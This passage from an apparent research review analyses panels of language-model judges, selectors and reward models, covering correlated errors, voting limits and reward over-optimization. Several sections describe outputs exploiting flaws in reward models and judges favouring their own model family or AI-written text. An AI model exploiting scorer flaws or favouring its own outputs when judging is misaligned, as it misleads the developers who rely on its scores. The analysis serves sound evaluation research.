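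Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four open families compare pairs of answers. They held the candidate's family fixed and changed the judge, so that they wouldn't mistake a family's better answers for bias in its judges. Judges from the candidate's own family favored it by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than other judges did. The choice of judges changed 18.5% of the outcomes relative to a panel balanced across families. Swapping the order of the two answers reversed 55.4% of the verdicts.

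A mixed panel can offset such family preferences, because they pull in different directions.

### A panel of nine judges

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) studied how much a mixed panel adds. The nine judges came from seven families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Llama 4 models, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. They judged 1,000 items from each of four tasks. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations. One hundred people had labeled each item in these three tasks, and their most common answer counted as correct. In RewardBench, which has fixed answers, a judge picks the better of two responses.

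| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Vote of all nine | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Vote if errors were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The panel effectively tied with its best judge on MNLI, where the gap was 0.2 points, or two items. It lost to that judge by 6.5 points on SNLI, 2.5 on AlphaNLI and 2.8 on RewardBench. Kohli picked the best judge using the same items on which the judges were scored, which favors that judge. If nine judges were equally accurate and their scores varied independently by chance, the top score would overstate a judge's real accuracy by about 1.7 points on SNLI, 1.3 on AlphaNLI and 1.0 on RewardBench. Chance could therefore explain a good part of the losses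 on AlphaNLI and RewardBench, but not the loss on SNLI.

To use the best judge, however, one has to know which it is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best on SNLI and RewardBench, but someone who chose it for that reason would have scored 68.3% on MNLI, 3.7 points below the panel. The average judge scored 67.5% on MNLI. Without relevant labels, the vote was a reasonable choice.

Adding more judges would have helped little. On MNLI, an average panel of five was worth 1.96 independent votes, and an unlimited number of judges would be worth at most 2.56. Removing a judge raised accuracy in six of nine cases. Accuracy rose by 1.3 points without Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors correlated strongly with those of Claude and GPT-4o.

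Using judges from different companies didn't help much either. Two judges from the same family had an error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for judges from different families. The three most correlated pairs all combined judges from different companies, with Claude and Gemini highest at 0.60. The least correlated pair, Gemini and Llama 4 Scout, had a correlation of 0.16, so pairs varied widely around the average. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93.

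Different prompts and more elaborate voting rules did not fix the panel's problems either. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised their error correlation on MNLI to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Weighting judges by accuracy changed almost nothing. Weights that also used the error correlations raised the panel's accuracy to 94.1% on RewardBench but lowered it to 86.2% on AlphaNLI. On the three tasks where the plain vote had been less accurate than the best judge, the vote with these weights was still less accurate.

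Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they seemed. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items and were wrong on 29 of them (9.1%), compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. A developer who sends only disputed items to a person would miss those 29. *JuryProbe* (2026) addresses this problem in fact-checking, where judges may all accept the same false claim, by estimating when agreement is risky and checking those claims against sources.

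### Are the reference labels to blame?

On an ambiguous sentence, the majority label from 100 people is not obviously correct. If 49 people choose one label and 48 another, a judge that sides with the 48 has hardly made an error, so nine judges that all do so have hardly made a correlated error. Kohli's sample contained many such items, because a third of it came from the items on which people disagreed most.

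The objection is partly right for MNLI. All the judges were wrong on the same 51 items, 36 of which came from the most disputed third. On average, 35% of the human annotators chose the answer that Kohli counted as the panel's error. The panel's 72% is therefore a poor estimate of how often its verdicts are unreasonable.

But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the correlation. Kohli also simulated human panels by drawing ten labels for each item from the 100 people's answers. The draws for each item are independent, so their errors correlate only because some items are more ambiguous than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. The ten human labels were worth 5.8 independent votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI, or error correlations of 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16. The models' correlations were two to nearly five times as high.

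Results were similar on clearer items. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes. On RewardBench, where the correct answer doesn't depend on human opinion, they were worth 1.99, the lowest figure of the four tasks.

Li and colleagues avoid the objection by comparing the judges with the full spread of human labels instead of the majority. By this standard, a judge is penalized little for choosing a popular minority answer. Their 32 judges still reproduced human opinion about as well as two to four randomly chosen people. Li and colleagues estimate that an unlimited number of similar judges would match at most 4.0 people. So the labels make the judges look less accurate than they are, but the judges also share errors that people don't.

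### Other panels of judges

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga and colleagues, 2024) popularized the idea of replacing one large judge with several small ones. It reported that a panel of smaller models from different companies did better than a single large judge on six datasets. Kohli notes that the paper compared the panel with the average individual judge, which is easier to beat than the best one, so the two results don't conflict.

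Sampling one judge several times helps even less than combining different judges. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested repeated verdicts on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons. They found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. At a correlation of 0.95, unlimited repeats are equivalent to about 1.05 independent votes. The smallest Qwen3 judge's accuracy rose from 46.3% with one verdict to 48.2% with five. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent.

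*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) compared 16 small judges on the easier task of deciding whether a solution is right when the reference answer is provided. The best judge, Phi-4, agreed with the answer key on 89.55% of 64,824 solutions. Of the ten possible three-judge juries drawn from the five best judges, the best scored 89.61% and the worst 88.82%. The best jury led Phi-4 by only half a standard error and could be identified only in hindsight. When judges debated before voting, they never did better than the strongest participant alone.

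A judge of a different design might make different errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared two *decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text, with fast versions of recent OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek models. The models judged essays, chatbot replies and other material that people had graded against written criteria.

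Rao and Callison-Burch examined the 84 errors that one decision model, Jev, made most confidently. The three language models gave the same wrong verdict in 96.0% of their judgments of those cases. Independent errors would have produced 50.3%, even after allowing for a shared tendency to grade strictly. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the share was 86.5%, compared with 47.9% expected from independent errors. Where several raters had graded Jev's confident errors, they had disagreed on most of them, so ambiguity may account for part of the overlap. But the language models also repeated errors on cases where the raters were unanimous.

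Combining judges helped little, much as in the other studies. A jury that took the median verdict never did significantly better than the most accurate judge. Rao and Callison-Burch also tried letting a decision model settle the cases it was confident about and pass the rest to a language model. With the fast models as backup, this beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even when they chose the confidence threshold in hindsight. The main benefit was lower cost, because the decision models are far cheaper to run.

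### Choosing diverse members without labels

Company names are a poor guide to which models make different errors. With enough labeled examples, someone who wants a diverse panel can compare the judges' errors directly. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and swapped at most two members, which improved accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The judges they removed ranked among the six most accurate, and those they added ranked 15th or lower.

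Tieman and Markou choose members without any labels, using only the models' replies to 100 open-ended prompts unrelated to the test questions. They measure how differently two models write by compressing their replies. If two replies share patterns, a compression program needs less space for both together than for each separately. For replies $x$ and $y$ with compressed sizes $C(x)$ and $C(y)$, the distance is

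$$\frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x), C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x), C(y)\}},$$

where $C(xy)$ is the compressed size of the two joined together. If the replies take 400 and 500 bytes separately and 800 together, the distance is (800 − 400)/500 = 0.8.

Length and the choice of characters also affect this distance. To remove their influence, Tieman and Markou shuffle the bytes of each reply, measure the distance again, and keep only the part of the original distance that the distance after shuffling doesn't predict. This remainder reflects the order and structure of the text.

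Among 38 models, pairs further apart by this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, after adjustment for ability and for differences in the meaning of their replies. The average rank correlation was a modest −0.22. Differences in meaning alone predicted shared errors poorly, so two models can express different opinions and still make the same mistakes.

Tieman and Markou then scored the diversity of all 501,942 possible groups of five models and compared the 200 most diverse with other groups of about the same ability. They identified each group's best member on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. The results are given as correct answers per 100 questions.

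| | Diverse groups | Groups of similar ability |
|---|---|---|
| Average member | 65.5 | 65.4 |
| Majority vote | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| Plurality vote | 78.1 | 76.8 |
| Best member | 84.7 | 84.4 |

Choosing members for diversity produced a little over one more correct answer per 100 under plurality voting. Under majority voting, it reduced wrong answers by about a tenth, from 12.7 to 11.4 per 100, because the members agreed on the same mistake less often. The method needs no labels. But most of the vote's lead over the average member came from voting itself. Groups not chosen for diversity already gained 11.4 points over their average member, compared with 12.6 for the diverse groups.

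Diversity also narrowed the gap between the plurality vote and the best member from 7.6 points to 6.6. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test so hard that the members were often wrong, the diverse groups gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 under majority voting but also 1.2 fewer correct ones, since they reached a majority less often. Tieman and Markou suggest that the gains are small partly because there is little diversity among existing models, even across 20 providers.

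Identifying the best panel member required half of each benchmark's answers. A developer without labels for the task would have to rely on results from other tasks, which would have been a mistake with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MNLI. A diverse panel is most useful when labels are missing and the realistic alternative is a model of unknown rank.

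## How accurate the selector must be

When most members of a panel make the same error, a majority vote repeats it. A selector can still return the right answer if at least one member gave it, but it can also discard a right answer from the best member. To beat the best member, the selector must replace more of that member's wrong answers with right ones than right answers with wrong ones.

### Two members

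Let $R$ be the share of questions that only the stronger member gets right, $\Omega$ the share that only the weaker member gets right, and $C$ the share that both get right. The stronger member's accuracy is $C+R$, and an oracle selector's is $C+R+\Omega$, so the oracle gains $\Omega$ over the stronger member. Since $R \ge \Omega$, this gain equals $\min(\Omega, R)$.

Suppose a real selector picks the right answer in a fraction $A$ of these disagreements, whichever member is right. Its accuracy is $C + A(\Omega+R)$, which exceeds $C+R$ only if

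$$A > \frac{R}{\Omega+R}.$$

In an invented example, the stronger member answers 80% of questions correctly and the weaker one 70%. Both are right on 62%, only the stronger on 18%, and only the weaker on 8%. To beat the stronger member alone, the selector must choose the correct answer on more than 18/26 = 69.2% of the questions that only one member gets right.

| Selector's accuracy on disagreements | Accuracy on all questions |
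|---|---|
| 50% | 75.0% |
| 65% | 78.9% |
| 69.2% | 80.0% |
| 75% | 81.5% |
| 90% | 85.4% |
| 100% (oracle) | 88.0% |

Following a selector that is right 65% of the time gives worse results than always using the stronger member's answer, even though the selector is clearly better than chance.

Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, call $\Omega$ the *headroom* and calculate it as half the difference between the disagreement rate and the accuracy gap. It averaged 7.5 percentage points across their 48 pairs of open-weight models. In the same terms, the required accuracy is

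$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\text{accuracy gap}}{\text{disagreement rate}}\right).$$

Shared errors therefore reduce the headroom and raise the accuracy the selector needs. If the two members in the example kept their accuracies but disagreed on only 14% of questions, the headroom would shrink from 8 points to 2 and the required accuracy would rise to 85.7%.

Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, relates the headroom to a correlation that takes the members' accuracies into account. With $p$ and $q$ for the accuracies of the stronger and weaker members,

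$$\Omega = q(1-p)(1-\phi_{\text{adj}}),$$

where $\phi_{\text{adj}}$ is the correlation between the members' successes divided by the highest value that their accuracies allow. If the errors in the example were independent, the headroom would be 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%. The actual 8% corresponds to an adjusted correlation of 0.43. Ali tested how well such figures predict the gain from a weighted vote of two models. The ordinary correlation explained at most 9% of the variation in gains on any of three tests, while the adjusted one explained 67% on a large set of graduate-level questions.

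### Which mistakes the selector makes

A selector may be better at recognizing one member's right answers than the other's. Let $\alpha$ be how often it switches to the weaker member when only that member is right, and $\gamma$ how often it switches when only the stronger one is right. Its gain over the stronger member is

$$\alpha\,\Omega - \gamma R.$$

Two selectors can each score 75% on a test with equal numbers of both kinds of disagreement and still differ in how much they improve on the stronger member. In the example above, a selector that catches 90% of the weaker member's solo successes and 60% of the stronger member's gains 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 points and loses 0.4 × 18 = 7.2, so it only ties with the stronger member. A selector that catches 60% of the weaker member's and 90% of the stronger member's gains 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 points and loses 0.1 × 18 = 1.8, so it beats the stronger member by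 3 points. A developer should therefore measure a selector on disagreements in their actual proportions.

When the first answer is usually as good as any other, a selector that only occasionally replaces a right answer with a wrong one can still cancel out many of its corrections. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) describes a language model that chose among answers sampled from Qwen3.6-35B on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The first sampled answer was right in 283 of 594 cases, and in another 18 the first answer was wrong but a right one was available. The selector chose a right answer in five of those 18 cases, but it replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 15 of the 283. With those 15 losses, it would have needed to correct at least 16 of the 18 to improve on the first answer.

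A selector that is not accurate enough on average can still help if it is more accurate when it is confident. Suppose the 65% selector is confident on half of the disagreements, and is right on 80% of those and 50% of the rest. If it overrules the stronger member only when it is confident, overall accuracy is 81.4% instead of 78.9%. It is therefore safer to keep the best member as the default and switch only on strong evidence than to choose afresh on every question.

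### Many candidates and an imperfect check

A common way to select among many candidates is to check each one and return any that passes. Iyengar gives an exact formula for this procedure. Suppose each candidate for a given task is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others. The selector accepts correct candidates at rate $\tau$ and wrong ones at rate $f$, returns a random accepted candidate, and fails if it accepts none.

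A candidate is both correct and accepted with probability $\tau p$, and accepted at all with probability $s = \tau p + f(1-p)$. An accepted candidate is therefore correct with probability $\tau p/s$. The chance that the selector accepts at least one of $N$ candidates is $1-(1-s)^N$, so the probability of success is

$$\frac{\tau p}{\tau p + f(1-p)}\left[1-(1-s)^N\right].$$

As $N$ grows, the bracketed term approaches 1, so the probability of success approaches the first factor. Adding candidates raises the chance that at least one passes, but not the chance that a passing candidate is correct.

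This limit exceeds a best member's accuracy $b$ when $\tau p(1-b) > b f(1-p)$, which rearranges to

$$\frac{f}{\tau} < \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-b}{b}.$$

If half the candidates are correct and the best member is right 80% of the time, the selector must accept wrong candidates at less than a quarter of the rate at which it accepts correct ones. The test suite introduced at the start passes 95% of correct programs and 20% of faulty ones, a ratio of 0.21, so it just meets this condition. As the number of candidates grows, the accuracy of its selections approaches 82.6%. The accuracy is 79.9% with four candidates and 81.5% with five, so it needs at least five to beat the best member. If only 30% of candidates are correct, the ratio must be below 0.11, and the same test suite can't beat the best member with any number of candidates.

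Rejecting correct candidates does the most harm when there are few candidates to choose from. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, a coding agent solved 32.5% of the problems with one attempt at each. Discarding attempts that a language-model checker rated below 0.5 lowered this to 25.1%, because the checker rejected some correct solutions and there were no other attempts to use instead.

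The formula applies to one task at a time, so using average figures for a mixed set can be badly misleading. Suppose candidates are right 90% of the time on half the tasks and 10% of the time on the other half. The average is still 50%, but the test suite's limit is 97.7% on the easy tasks and 34.5% on the hard ones, or 66.1% overall, which is now well below the best member's accuracy.

Real tasks vary about this much. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved the average problem in Iyengar's mathematics set 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage, but measured coverage was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Voting accuracy stayed near 43% even as coverage reached 98%, because extra samples only make it clearer which answer the model gives most often, and that answer is wrong on many problems.

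Candidates from another model add coverage only if that model does better on the tasks where the original model still fails. Adding Gemma-7B's answers to Llama's would have raised success by five points if the two models had failed independently. The actual gain was 1.6 points because their success rates on individual problems were correlated at 0.80.

### Asking more judges

A developer might try to lower the false acceptance rate by asking several judges about each candidate and taking a majority. Let $T_k$ and $F_k$ be the rates at which a majority of $k$ verdicts accepts correct and wrong candidates. The limit on success becomes $pT_k/(pT_k+(1-p)F_k)$, which depends on the judges only through the ratio $F_k/T_k$. Iyengar's condition follows directly: $k$ verdicts give a lower limit than one exactly when

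$$\frac{F_k}{F_1} > \frac{T_k}{T_1}.$$

Extra verdicts do harm, in other words, when they multiply false acceptances by more than they multiply true ones.

This can happen because a majority vote amplifies whatever most judges already believe. In one of Iyengar's examples, 60% of wrong answers each fool a judge 75% of the time, and the other 40% do so 5% of the time. A single judge accepts 47% of wrong answers on average, while the majority of a very large panel accepts 60%. If judges always accept the same 90% of correct answers and always reject the other 10%, majority voting doesn't change the true acceptance rate. With 40% of candidates correct, the limit then falls from 56% to 50%. If each correct answer instead convinces a judge 60% of the time, the majority accepts all correct answers and the limit rises from 46% to 53%, even though the majority also accepts more wrong answers than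 a single judge does.

Iyengar measured both effects with eight language-model judges, drawing one at random for each verdict.

| Nine verdicts instead of one | MATH-500 (mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in acceptance of wrong answers | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Change in acceptance of correct answers | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Average limit on success | 0.718 to 0.717 | 0.569 to 0.638 |
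| Change in success with 64 candidates | about zero | +4.8 points |

For a third of the 11,015 wrong answers on MATH-500, at least six of the eight judges accepted the answer. Because most judges accept these answers, more verdicts from the same judges make it more certain that the answers will be accepted. Extra verdicts lowered the limit on 61% of the MATH-500 tasks and raised it on 86% of the GPQA tasks. A developer can't assume either pattern holds for a new task without checking some labeled answers.

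A theorem in Lu (2026), *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, applies to a checker that gives independent verdicts and accepts each output either at least two thirds of the time or at most one third. The majority of $N$ verdicts on an output then differs from the checker's more likely verdict with probability at most $e^{-N/18}$. This guarantees only consistency, so if the checker usually accepts a wrong answer, a majority of many verdicts will almost certainly accept it too.

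### A faulty majority

The jury theorems assume that someone counts the votes correctly. John von Neumann studied what happens when the counter is unreliable too, in work from 1952 on building dependable computers from undependable parts. A three-input majority gate is a component that returns whichever value at least two of its inputs have. Suppose each input is wrong with probability $a$, independently, and the gate itself reverses its output with probability $\varepsilon$. The majority of the inputs is wrong with probability $M(a) = 3a^2 - 2a^3$, so the gate's output is wrong with probability

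$$\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)M(a).$$

The gate tolerates the most noise when its inputs are barely better than chance. If $a = \tfrac12 - x$ for a small $x$, a perfect majority increases the advantage over chance from $x$ to about $1.5x$. The gate's own failures multiply that advantage by $1-2\varepsilon$, so the output is better than the inputs only if $1.5(1-2\varepsilon) > 1$, or $\varepsilon < 1/6$. If the gate fails one time in six or more, its output is less reliable than its inputs whenever those inputs are better than chance.

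Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, extended the threshold to larger odd gates. For $k$ inputs it is

$$\varepsilon_k = \frac12 - \frac{2^{k-2}}{k\binom{k-1}{(k-1)/2}},$$

which gives 23.3% for five inputs and 27.1% for seven.

The same arithmetic applies to a language model that reads three answers and reports the majority but sometimes misreports it. The more accurate the answers are, the less often the model can misreport and still improve on a single answer. If each answer is wrong 10% of the time, a perfect majority would be wrong 2.8% of the time, and the model must misreport less than 7.6% of the time to improve on a single answer. Repeating the process can't remove the model's own errors. If it misreports 5% of the time, the error rate settles at about 5.9% as more layers of majorities are added. Real models' failures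 also tend to coincide, whereas von Neumann assumed that gates fail independently.

### Picking the highest score

Reward models and many judges give scores, and the usual rule is to keep the candidate with the highest one. Let a candidate's score be its quality plus an error, $S = Q + E$. Suppose quality follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_Q^2$, and the error is independent of it, with mean zero and variance $\sigma_E^2$. The expected quality of a candidate with score $s$ is then

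$$E[Q \mid S=s] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_E^2}(s-\mu).$$

The fraction is the share of score variation that comes from quality. If quality and error vary equally, a candidate that scores 4 above the mean is on average only 2 above it in quality.

The highest of $N$ scores has an expected value of $\mu + m_N\sqrt{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_E^2}$, where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard bell curve, about 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for a hundred. Putting this into the previous formula gives the expected quality of the best of $N$:

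$$\mu + m_N\,\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_E^2}}.$$

The expected error in the chosen candidate's score also grows with $m_N$, so a larger search inflates the top score more. Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*. Even when every estimate is unbiased, the option that looks best is usually worse than its estimate, because picking the highest estimate tends to pick one that is too high by chance.

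With normal errors, the curse makes the selected candidate worse than its score suggests but does no harm, since quality still rises with $N$. Rare, large errors can do harm. The table assumes that quality has a mean of 0 and that quality and ordinary errors each have a variance of 1. In the last column, one candidate in a thousand exploits a flaw in the scorer and outscores every ordinary candidate, although its quality is only average.

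| Candidates | Expected top score, normal errors | Its quality | Quality when one in 1,000 exploits a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

Testing the scorer on a few hundred ordinary candidates could easily miss the flaw, but a search through 10,000 would almost certainly find it.

As $N$ grows, the success rate on right-or-wrong answers approaches the share of the very highest-scoring candidates that are correct, which depends on the task. In Iyengar's analysis, keeping the answer with the highest combined score from a set of judges and reward models succeeded on 86% to 93% of MATH-500 problems, while selecting by the judges' verdicts succeeded on about 81%. On GPQA, the same method succeeded on only about 43%, less than a single verdict from one judge (46% to 49%).

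### Why the noisiest member wins too often

The curse is worse when the selector scores some members' outputs less reliably than others'. Suppose two members supply equally many candidates, and each member's candidates have an average quality of 0 with a variance of 1. The scoring errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for the steady member and 2 for the noisy one. About 0.4% of the steady member's candidates score above 3, compared with 9% of the noisy member's, so the noisy member supplies about 96% of all candidates above that score. But a candidate that scores 3 has an expected quality of 2.4 if it comes from the steady member and 0.6 if it comes from the noisy one.

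To fix this, the selector can pull each score toward its member's average before comparing scores, using the formula for $E[Q \mid S=s]$ with that member's error variance. A candidate from the noisy member would then need a score of 12 to match a 3 from the steady one. This requires labeled examples to estimate each member's error variance.

The same effect can make members look more complementary than they are. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* examines five copies of a vision-language model whose training differed only in the random seed. Each copy answered each of 240 geometry problems 16 times, and a problem counted as covered if a copy solved it at least 10% of the time. Choosing the best copy for each problem seemed to cover 11.3 percentage points more problems than the best single copy. When the researchers randomly shuffled the results among the copies, the gap still averaged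 9.6 points. When they chose copies using half of the responses and scored them on the other half, the gap fell to 2.0 points.

The paper also extends the two-member condition to any number of members. If members differ on a share $D$ of problems and the oracle's gain is $L$, a selector must choose adequately on more than $1 - L/D$ of those problems. This threshold is only 51.8% on the raw figures, but no selector tested produced a detectable gain. The low threshold was unreliable because luck inflated the measured opportunity.

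### Reward over-optimization

Developers train reward models to predict which answers people prefer, then use them to pick answers or to train other models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far such selection can go before it makes the chosen answers worse. Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as true quality. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on preference labels from the large one and used them to select from as many as 60,000 answers.

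As selection became stronger, true quality first rose and then fell, while the small models' scores kept rising. Gao and colleagues measured the strength of selection by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which expresses how far the chosen answers' distribution has moved from the original one. For the best of $n$ answers it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ for its square root, true quality followed

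$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data, unrelated to the earlier $\alpha$. Quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose this curve using up to 1,000 answers and then found that it held up to 60,000.

The rising part resembles the normal-error model, in which the gain grows roughly with the square root of $\log n$. Gao and colleagues point out that this model can't explain the fall, because it implies that a higher score always means higher expected quality. Some errors must have had a different distribution or depended on quality. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn high scores, showed a similar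 rise and fall.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much selection a given amount of data can support. They prove that the gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ the permitted KL divergence. Comparisons reveal nothing about answers outside the data in their model, so a small dataset limits how good a choice anyone can make. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, further optimization brings no reliable gain and may do harm. The formula fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons closely, explaining 97% to 99% of the variation. It also implies steeply diminishing returns. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 would raise the achievable gain by only about 12%.

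### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble of reward models can score each answer, which applies averaging to the selector instead of the candidates. Aouad and colleagues cite studies by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) and Coste and colleagues (2024) among the evidence that ensembles and deliberately pessimistic scoring can reduce over-optimization.

Averaging reward models' scores helps less when their errors are correlated. If answer quality and reward model error each have a variance of 1, using one reward model to choose from 100 answers gives an average quality gain of 1.77. Averaging five with independent errors would give a gain of 2.29, close to the 2.51 from a perfect scorer. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, averaging five would give 1.98, and averaging an unlimited number would give only 2.05.

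Averaging the scores of several reward models may not stop an answer that exploits a flaw in one of them, because one extreme score can pull up the mean. A pessimistic rule uses the lowest score that any of the models gives, so an answer has to exploit a flaw in every model to get an undeserved high score. If three reward models each had an unrelated flaw that one answer in a thousand exploited, only one answer in a billion would exploit all three. But the rule doesn't protect against a flaw that all three share. If one answer in 2,000 exploits such a flaw, a search through 10,000 answers has a 99% chance of finding at least one. Reward models trained on the same human preferences are likely to share some flaws.

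### When the candidates change

A selector's acceptance rates can change when the candidates do. One example is collecting mathematical solutions for training by sampling a model until a checker accepts one. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had human experts re-examine accepted solutions, grouped by how many attempts the model had needed.

| Attempts needed | Wrong, according to human experts | Wrong, according to the stricter of two AI judges |
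|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% |

Much of the pattern arises because problems that take more attempts are harder. Suppose a checker accepts all correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. If the model solves a problem half the time, 9% of accepted solutions are wrong. If it solves a problem 10% of the time, 47% are wrong. More attempts at a given problem don't make an accepted solution less likely to be correct, but they add solutions to problems the model rarely solves. The same checker therefore produces worse labels on harder problems, where a developer most needs help.

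Stronger models can also produce mistakes that are harder to catch. Iyengar used extensive tests to identify wrong programs written for HumanEval, a set of programming problems. HumanEval's original, less extensive tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Similarly, 16 of 19 reward models scored a larger Llama model's wrong answers above a fixed threshold more often than a smaller one's. The difference disappeared when Iyengar reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, but this adjustment isn't possible with pass-or-fail tests because they have no threshold.

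A selector can also favor a source for reasons unrelated to quality. Judges tend to favor models similar to themselves. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) also found that language models choosing between products or academic papers preferred those described by a language model to those described by people, though the AI-written descriptions may have been better.

The two-member condition shows how much harm such a preference would do where people's work is usually better. Suppose a person's work is better on 60% of tasks and a model's on 40%. Suppose also that the model, acting as selector, picks its own work 90% of the time when that work is better and 70% of the time when it is worse. It would choose correctly on 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 54% of tasks, while always taking the person's work would be correct on 60%. Repeating the judgment wouldn't help, because the preference pushes every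 verdict in the same direction.

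## Experiments in choosing among several models' answers

A few experiments report enough to show how much real selectors improve on the best single model. A useful measure, which Kerschke and colleagues apply to solvers, is the fraction of the gap between that model's accuracy and the pool's coverage that the selector closes.

Nee and colleagues combined several models' answers to multiple-choice questions. *CodeMonkeys* (Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues, 2025) chose among proposed fixes to real software problems. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) used 33 models to choose among answers written by a single model. Where all the candidates come from one model or system, "best member" in the table means its accuracy with a single attempt.

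| Candidates | Selector | Best member | Selected | Coverage | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven models' answers (Nee and colleagues) | Vote weighted by past accuracy | 95.3% | 96.2% | 99.8% | 20% |
| Three small models' answers (Nee and colleagues) | Vote weighted by past accuracy | 78.8% | 79.7% | 90.3% | 7% |
| Five systems' software fixes (Ehrlich and colleagues) | Model that writes and runs tests | 62.8% | 66.2% | 80.8% | 19% |
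| Ten fixes from one system (Ehrlich and colleagues) | Model that writes and runs tests | 45.8% | 57.4% | 69.8% | 48% |
| 100 answers from a large model (Saad-Falcon and colleagues) | 33 weighted verifiers | 68.4% | 87.7% | 91.9% | 82% |
| 100 answers from a small model (Saad-Falcon and colleagues) | Small weighted verifiers | 47.2% | 70.0% | 97.4% | 45% |

Every selector beat the best single model in its pool, but those that chose among different models' answers closed at most a fifth of the gap. Selectors that chose among one model's answers closed more, partly because they were compared with a single attempt by that model, which is easier to beat than the best of several models.

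### Weights from past accuracy

Nee and colleagues built a selector that weights each model's vote by the log-odds that the model is right, following the jury theorems. The weights vary by subject, but if based on overall accuracy they would be 3.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.6 for Claude Sonnet 4, 1.6 for GPT-4o, and between 0.5 and 1.3 for the other four models. Gemini's vote would then outweigh those of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini combined, but not Claude's combined with any other model's.

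The paper's 67.7% recovery figure uses the plurality vote as its baseline, and the 7.6-point gain over that baseline has a 95% interval of 5.1 to 10.7 points. The paper gives no interval for the 0.9-point gain over Gemini, but the counts allow a rough test. The selector answered 534 of 555 questions correctly, and Gemini answered 529. In the most favorable case, the selector corrected Gemini five times and never overruled a right answer. Five fair coin tosses all land the same way about 6% of the time, so even this case would be weak evidence that the selector is better than Gemini, and any harmful switches would make it weaker.

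The result for the three small models is similar. The selector got 478 of 600 questions right, and the best model got 473. At least one model was right on 542. The paper reports a recovery of 36.0%, again measured from plurality. Measured from the best model, the selector gained 5 questions out of a possible 69.

### Consensus and diversity among programs

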